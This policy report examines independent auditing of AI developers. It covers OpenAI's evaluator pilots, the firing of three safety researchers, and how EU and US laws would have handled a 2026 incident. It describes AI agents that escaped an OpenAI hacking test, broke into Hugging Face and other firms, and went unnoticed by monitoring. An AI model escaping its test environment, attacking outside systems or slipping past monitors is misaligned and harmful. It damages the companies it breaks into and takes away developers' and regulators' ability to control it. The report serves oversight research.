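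OpenAI told its critics that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company expected to "deepen these relationships over time" and share what it learned. OpenAI also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

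No industry standards exist, as Anthropic also said in September, but a company can keep its own promise without them. Anthropic's agreement to give METR employee-level access shows that a developer can at least commit to such access without a standard, although outsiders can't yet tell how much METR sees in practice. OpenAI linked its November programme to the White House Accord, which the programme plausibly satisfies. According to thezvi, OpenAI did not mention Altman's September pledge.

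A pilot is still a sensible start, because both sides can learn how to handle secrets before the evaluators see more of them. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access and disclosure, but said a truly independent assessment requires the same access an employee has. The planned second stage of Transluce's work, with more models and deeper access, somewhat supports OpenAI's claim that it will go further "over time". A dated plan for all four assessors would be better evidence, since without dates OpenAI could postpone indefinitely.

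### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni said he had also worked on the investigation. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

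OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduced a statement in which the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

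The researchers gave a different account. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He called the stated reason a pretext and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns to the three researchers in writing.

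Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done or when, and that talking to METR had been his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor what agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). CNBC, however, described both him and Balesni as believing that their communication with evaluators had caused their dismissals.

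The two sides may partly be describing the same events. If an employee gave METR a document without permission, OpenAI could call it mishandling information while the employee considered it part of working with an evaluator. OpenAI has not publicly said what information was involved, who received it, or which rule each researcher broke. The researchers have not published any written reasons from the company, and Korbak says he never received any. It is therefore not established that the researchers leaked secrets, that OpenAI punished them for talking to evaluators, or that it wanted to silence their warnings. OpenAI may have a legitimate reason not to publish details about former employees, but without those details nobody outside the company can check its account.

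Whoever is right, other employees have seen the company's main contact with METR lose his job over how he communicated with METR, which gives them an obvious reason to say less to the next evaluator. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to the three or to outsiders, though his account is second-hand and he has a stake in the dispute.

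On 8 October, the three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, asking the company to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion between those researchers and its staff. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations. The three had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not cut METR off, as the November agreement shows, but the assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back".

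OpenAI could make embedded evaluators' interviews more useful without reopening the three cases. It could put in writing which subjects employees may discuss with the evaluators, promise not to punish honest mistakes in those conversations, and let someone outside management rule on alleged breaches. Anthropic has already told its employees they may share confidential information with METR for METR's investigation of incidents at Anthropic. A similar permission at OpenAI would have to cover people who are not on the approved list, because those who know what went wrong may be among them.

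## Laws that give auditors and regulators a right to see

OpenAI can decide which of its employees talk to Apollo because Apollo works under a contract that OpenAI was free to refuse. A law can take that choice away, but only if it specifies who may demand access, to what, and how soon. It must also specify who chooses and pays the auditor, who receives the unredacted report, what the public gets, and what penalty the developer faces for refusing.

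One weak provision in an audit law can undermine the others. Giving an auditor access to every log does the public little good if the developer is allowed to keep the report private, and a duty to publish is weak if the penalty for ignoring it is less than a day's revenue.

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 cover AI systems in general. The other American laws below apply to "frontier" models, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The laws differ widely in the access they give.

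| Law | Status | Who may demand access | To what | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | European Commission and experts it appoints | Documents, information, the model, source code | By the date in the request |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No auditor; developers must report critical incidents to the state | The incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
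| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; main deadlines in 2028 and 2029 | Nobody | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No auditor; developers must report incidents to the state | The incident report | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 | An independent auditor | Evidence of compliance and internal controls | Yearly; incident reports within 72 hours |
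| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill in committee | An independent auditor | Materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit | Yearly |
| FRONTIER Act, ongoing assessment | Bill in committee | A federally licensed organisation | The same, including for models used only internally | On request; reports at least every six months |

They also differ in who controls the auditor and the report.

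| Law | Who chooses and pays | Who gets the full report | What the public gets | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission appoints its own experts | The Commission | Nothing automatically | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | No auditor | No audit report | The developer's own safety documents | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No auditor | No audit report | The developer's own safety documents | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
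| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, at least | A published audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer | The developer, and the Commerce Department if the public version has cuts | A summary and a redacted report | $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, ongoing assessment | The developer, from a list of licensed organisations | The Commerce Department and the developer at the same time | A summary and a redacted report | $1 million a day |

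### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documents that providers of general-purpose models must keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 93 lets it demand fixes and, if necessary, restrict or recall the model. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine under Article 101.

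These rights belong to the Commission, so METR or a university can use them only if the Commission appoints it. Article 92 mentions access through an API, "further appropriate technical means" and source code, which leaves open whether the Commission may also inspect activations or training logs.

Developers who sign the EU code of practice promise independent evaluations of models that pose serious risks, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The developer still chooses the evaluator, and a company that offered terms no good evaluator would accept might try to claim that it found nobody qualified.

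Signatories to the code also agree that, after release, they will give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the chain of thought and versions with the fewest safeguards, and will not retaliate against good-faith testing and publication. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but signing the code is voluntary.

### California's narrow definition of an incident

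The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) relies on developers to disclose information themselves. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek penalties (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025).

The law counts only four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

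- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

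Goyal and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger this duty. Around 700 agents broke into another company, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth category is the closest fit. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But the state would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that this revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

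The injury requirement is a poor way to decide which AI incidents must be reported, because whether a break-in hurts anyone may depend on which computers the agents happen to reach. The same failure of control could shut down a hospital next time, and officials who hear only about cases with victims would miss the earlier warning.

California's two newer laws prepare the market for auditors but give them no rights. Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", expert auditors that the state will designate. The law does not require any developer to hire one, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In a lawsuit over harm, a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence, but not as conclusive. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version favoured developers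 more, because it would have presumed that developers of certified models had taken reasonable care.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and from then on bars anyone unregistered from selling the audits it covers. The auditor must give its report to the company it audited, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The register would help buyers avoid fraudulent auditors, but it wouldn't require OpenAI to give an auditor access.

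Neither New York's RAISE Act nor California law requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### The first American audit duty

Illinois is the exception. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, days before the attack on Hugging Face. The law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and includes an audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls that requirement a first in the United States.

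Illinois will require developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify under the law, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks the developer's compliance with the law and assesses its internal controls. The law also sets requirements for the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

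These audits can test claims that nobody outside the company can test now. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to having a person review every alert from the system that monitors its agents. An auditor could compare the alerts with the review records and find that staff had ignored a third of the alerts. But if the developer commits only to "appropriate monitoring", the auditor has much less to check.

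Employees can help auditors find such gaps. Large developers in Illinois must run an anonymous reporting channel, give employees who file complaints monthly updates, and summarise complaints for directors every quarter. An auditor who reads those summaries could use them to decide what to examine.

The penalties are small for the largest developers. According to Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Only the state attorney general can enforce the penalties.

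### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees that day as the latest action. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

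The bill would require developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also need an ongoing assessment of whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the organisations that carry out these assessments.

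The rules on redaction are better than those in most evaluators' contracts. The assessor would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and the redacted report, and would have to give a reason for the redactions. If the Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought the redactions were too broad, the Under Secretary would have to review them within 30 days and could read the full text.

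Disputes over access have no such procedure. The developer must provide what is "reasonably necessary", and if it refuses, the assessor must describe the limitation in its report. The assessor can also refer the refusal to the attorney general, who can ask a court for an order and a penalty. Getting a court order could take far longer than 30 days, while the model remains in use. The Under Secretary should have the power to rule on access as quickly as on redactions.

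The developer could forbid the compliance auditor from taking notes or making copies, which would make it hard to compare hundreds of alerts with hundreds of reviews. Its restrictions on the licensed assessor, by contrast, must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The same standard should apply to its restrictions on the auditor.

If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the first compliance audits would be due a year later. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have another year after the first suitable licence was issued, so their assessments might not begin before mid-2028.

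The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the bill would also block state rules on third-party audits, transparency and incident reports, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. Developers would gain a single standard, which is valuable because three overlapping audits would mostly produce paperwork. But if Congress blocked the Illinois audit before the federal one was ready, there might be a period with neither audit in place.

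### The July incident under each law

Most of these duties had not yet taken effect in July 2026, so a fairer test is to assume each law was fully in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

| Law | Report to officials | Access to the transcripts | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, within five days | For the Commission, on request, with a possible gap for the unreleased model | Not required |
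| California SB 53 | Probably not | No | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Doubtful | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Doubtful | Perhaps for the auditor, if needed to check compliance | An audit report, not the transcripts |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, within 72 hours | Yes, for the licensed assessor | A summary and a redacted report |

Signatories to the European code, including OpenAI, are expected to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of it. This makes the European duty much broader than California's. The report would go to the Commission in confidence, so outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had filed one.

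The Commission could then have asked for the transcripts. But about 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released, and the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI could argue that the exemption covered those agents. The Commission could reply that the attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, and that the code covers risks during development. OpenAI would not necessarily win, but the dispute could delay access.

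The FRONTIER Act would close most of that gap because it explicitly covers internal use. It also counts loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody is injured. Agents that break out of a test and attack another company are a natural example, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control" and OpenAI might object that it could have switched the agents off at any time.

OpenAI would have had to report the breach within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The company learned of the breach about a week after the attack, so officials might have heard around day ten. The Under Secretary could then have ordered a special assessment, with access to staff and records. By contrast, the three investigators at OpenAI had to negotiate for their transcripts and could not examine the company's safeguards.

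A duty to report incidents can't help when the developer doesn't know an incident happened. Anthropic discovered its own break-ins only when it reviewed old tests in July, and two of the three companies had not noticed the attacks. An auditor who had examined the logs earlier might have found the break-ins. The harmful runs were so rare that a small random sample would probably have missed them, so the auditor would have done better to search for internet connections from tests that were supposed to have none.

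Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that no independent institution would have uncovered the July incidents if the companies had stayed silent. The claim is too strong for OpenAI, because Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity itself, but it is much more convincing for Anthropic. Freedman and Hadfield wrote in support of the FRONTIER Act, and Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation with a stake in the debate.

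### What the government learns and keeps

Giving officials access to evidence does not always inform the public. In June 2026, Trump administration officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The center was expected to keep testing models and sharing results within the government.

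The pause coincided with a new executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of powerful models up to 30 days before release. In August, officials described the review framework to a few technology firms and said the White House would not publish it, Semafor reported, citing people familiar with the meeting. Companies that had not been invited couldn't judge whether to take part.

More than two dozen organisations, from the free-market R Street Institute to the consumer group Public Citizen, then asked the White House to release the framework. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records.

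The government has good reasons to keep some test results secret. A report explaining how to make Mythos attack a power station would be dangerous. But describing who reviews a model, for how long and against what standard would help an attacker very little. Britain's institute also showed that a government can publish useful findings about a dangerous model when it released its report on Mythos.

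The FRONTIER Act would require some publication but exempt assessment reports and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act. If a developer cut too much from the public version, a journalist could not request the original from the Commerce Department or demand a review of the cuts. Congress could keep the exemption for real secrets and still let journalists and researchers ask for such a review.

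### Researchers' rights under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, a right that AI evaluators lack.

A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the researcher's independence, funding and plans for protecting the data. The regulator then sends the request to the platform. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, and only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must also suggest another way to answer the request. The regulator decides whether to accept the change. The researcher has to publish the results free of charge.

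This procedure would solve several problems that evaluators have with AI developers. For example, a researcher who wanted OpenAI's transcripts from after 13 July would not need an invitation from OpenAI. OpenAI could object that some transcripts contained confidential information, but it would have to offer an alternative, such as letting the researcher read them on its premises, and someone else would rule on the objection. The duty to publish would also prevent the researcher and OpenAI from agreeing to keep the findings secret.

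The act separately requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. They must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, and later publish the report. They can remove confidential information from the public version, but regulators receive the full one. The law limits what other business the auditor can do with the platform, but the platform still picks the auditor, so this part of the law has the same weakness as the American audits.

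Enforcement has been slow. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025. The fine covered three breaches, one of which was obstructing researchers' access to public data, partly through terms of use that banned automated collection. The other two were misleading verification badges and an inadequate archive of advertisements.

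The decision shows that a regulator can treat restrictive terms of use as a breach of the law. No authority did this for the researchers Facebook banned in 2021. But X could keep researchers out for the two years the case took. At that speed, an AI evaluator might not get access to a model until long after its developer had replaced it. The case also concerned public data, so it is weak evidence of how well regulators would handle a dispute over a developer's internal logs.

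### Making refusal more expensive

Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug counts as adulterated if the factory's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in. Selling an adulterated drug across state lines is illegal. The Food and Drug Administration therefore doesn't have to prove that the drug is contaminated before acting against a manufacturer that keeps inspectors out.

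A developer may lose less money by paying a daily fine than by allowing an audit that could hurt its sales. Halting sales when a developer refuses access reverses that incentive. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year and expects an embarrassing report to cost it 1% of that, or $500 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could refuse access for 500 days before the maximum penalty for a single violation reached $500 million. If refusal stopped its sales, it would lose that much in less than four days.

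The EU's maximum fine of 3%, or $1.5 billion for this company, would also exceed the expected loss. But the Commission would first have to establish the breach, and it might impose a much smaller fine.

Copying the drug rule exactly would be unwise, because a disagreement about one log could take a product away from millions of people and from hospitals and businesses that depend on it. Legislators could limit the rule to new releases and let a judge suspend it within days if the auditor's demand was unreasonable. The rule would still miss models that a developer uses only internally, because the developer doesn't sell them. To cover those models, the law would have to stop the developer from using them until the auditor had access.

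The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. It would be hard for the Secretary to show such a risk if the developer had withheld the evidence.

### Cost, leaks, capture and box-ticking

Cost is a serious objection for smaller developers but a weak one for the largest. If a yearly audit cost $10 million, a company just above the Illinois threshold of $500 million in revenue would spend about 2% of its revenue on it. A start-up that only just met the FRONTIER Act's thresholds could pay $30 million over three years in which it earned $50 million, although it would also have spent $1 billion on AI. Anthropic expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in its voluntary evaluation work with Accenture. Legislators could scale the audit to the developer's size.

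Governments have costs too. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the state's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on a 2025 version of the auditor register, even though no California law requires anyone to hire the auditors on it.

The risk of leaks is a better reason to control how auditors work than to keep them out. The FRONTIER Act allows inspection on the developer's premises, and earlier pilots showed that evaluators can work on company devices. A legal right to audit also makes leaks easier to punish, because a licensed auditor could lose its licence.

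The most serious objection is that auditors may be captured by their clients, since nearly every American proposal lets the developer choose its auditor. Suppose five organisations are licensed, and each independently has a 20% chance of being lenient on a particular question. The developer has a 20% chance of getting a lenient auditor if a public body picks one at random, but a 67% chance of finding at least one if it can sound out all five first.

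Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent this kind of shopping. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body to inspect the auditors. Their model for that body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor had also earned consulting fees from the company. California dropped a waiting period from AB 1405. An early version banned auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bans this only while they are taking part in the audit.

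The FRONTIER Act would give assessors a selfish reason to report problems. An assessor would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. But the bill would also protect assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which removes another reason to be careful. Some protection is sensible, because few organisations would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. A cap on damages would provide that protection and still leave assessors partly liable.

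A compliance audit is most likely to fail by becoming a box-ticking exercise. A company can write a safety framework that requires little, follow it perfectly and pass. In July, OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the staff running the test. If OpenAI's framework had not promised such an alert, an auditor checking only compliance might have found nothing wrong.

The FRONTIER Act's ongoing assessment is better because the assessor judges whether the safeguards are adequate. But the Act counts safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and honest experts could disagree widely about both. An assessor who expects a model to cure diseases could excuse almost any weakness in the safeguards. Regulators would need to add specific minimum requirements, such as how quickly a developer must detect an agent that leaves its test environment.

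Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, and they want extra reviews after a major release or incident. Without such rules, a yearly audit in Illinois could certify safeguards that the developer replaces a month later. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by giving assessors seven days to report when they realise an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

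### Waiting for a lawsuit

A court can compel disclosure without any of these laws. In discovery, California could demand OpenAI's internal messages about the Hugging Face attack and question employees under oath. Discovery is broader than most audits, which focus on a safety framework and its controls. A company that expects a lawsuit must also preserve relevant records.

But discovery is slow. California sued in November, about four months after the attack. The two sides can argue for months over which records are relevant, secret or legally privileged. Judges often let companies mark documents as confidential, so evidence may reach only the state's lawyers. A settlement can also end the case before anyone presents the evidence in public. In the states' case against Meta, some evidence came out only because the trial began before the company settled.

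Auditors and courts can only examine records that still exist. OpenAI erased the agents' early messages when it replaced the software on 6 July, apparently before it knew that anyone would need them. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for at least five years, but this might not cover a transcript that no assessor had yet requested.
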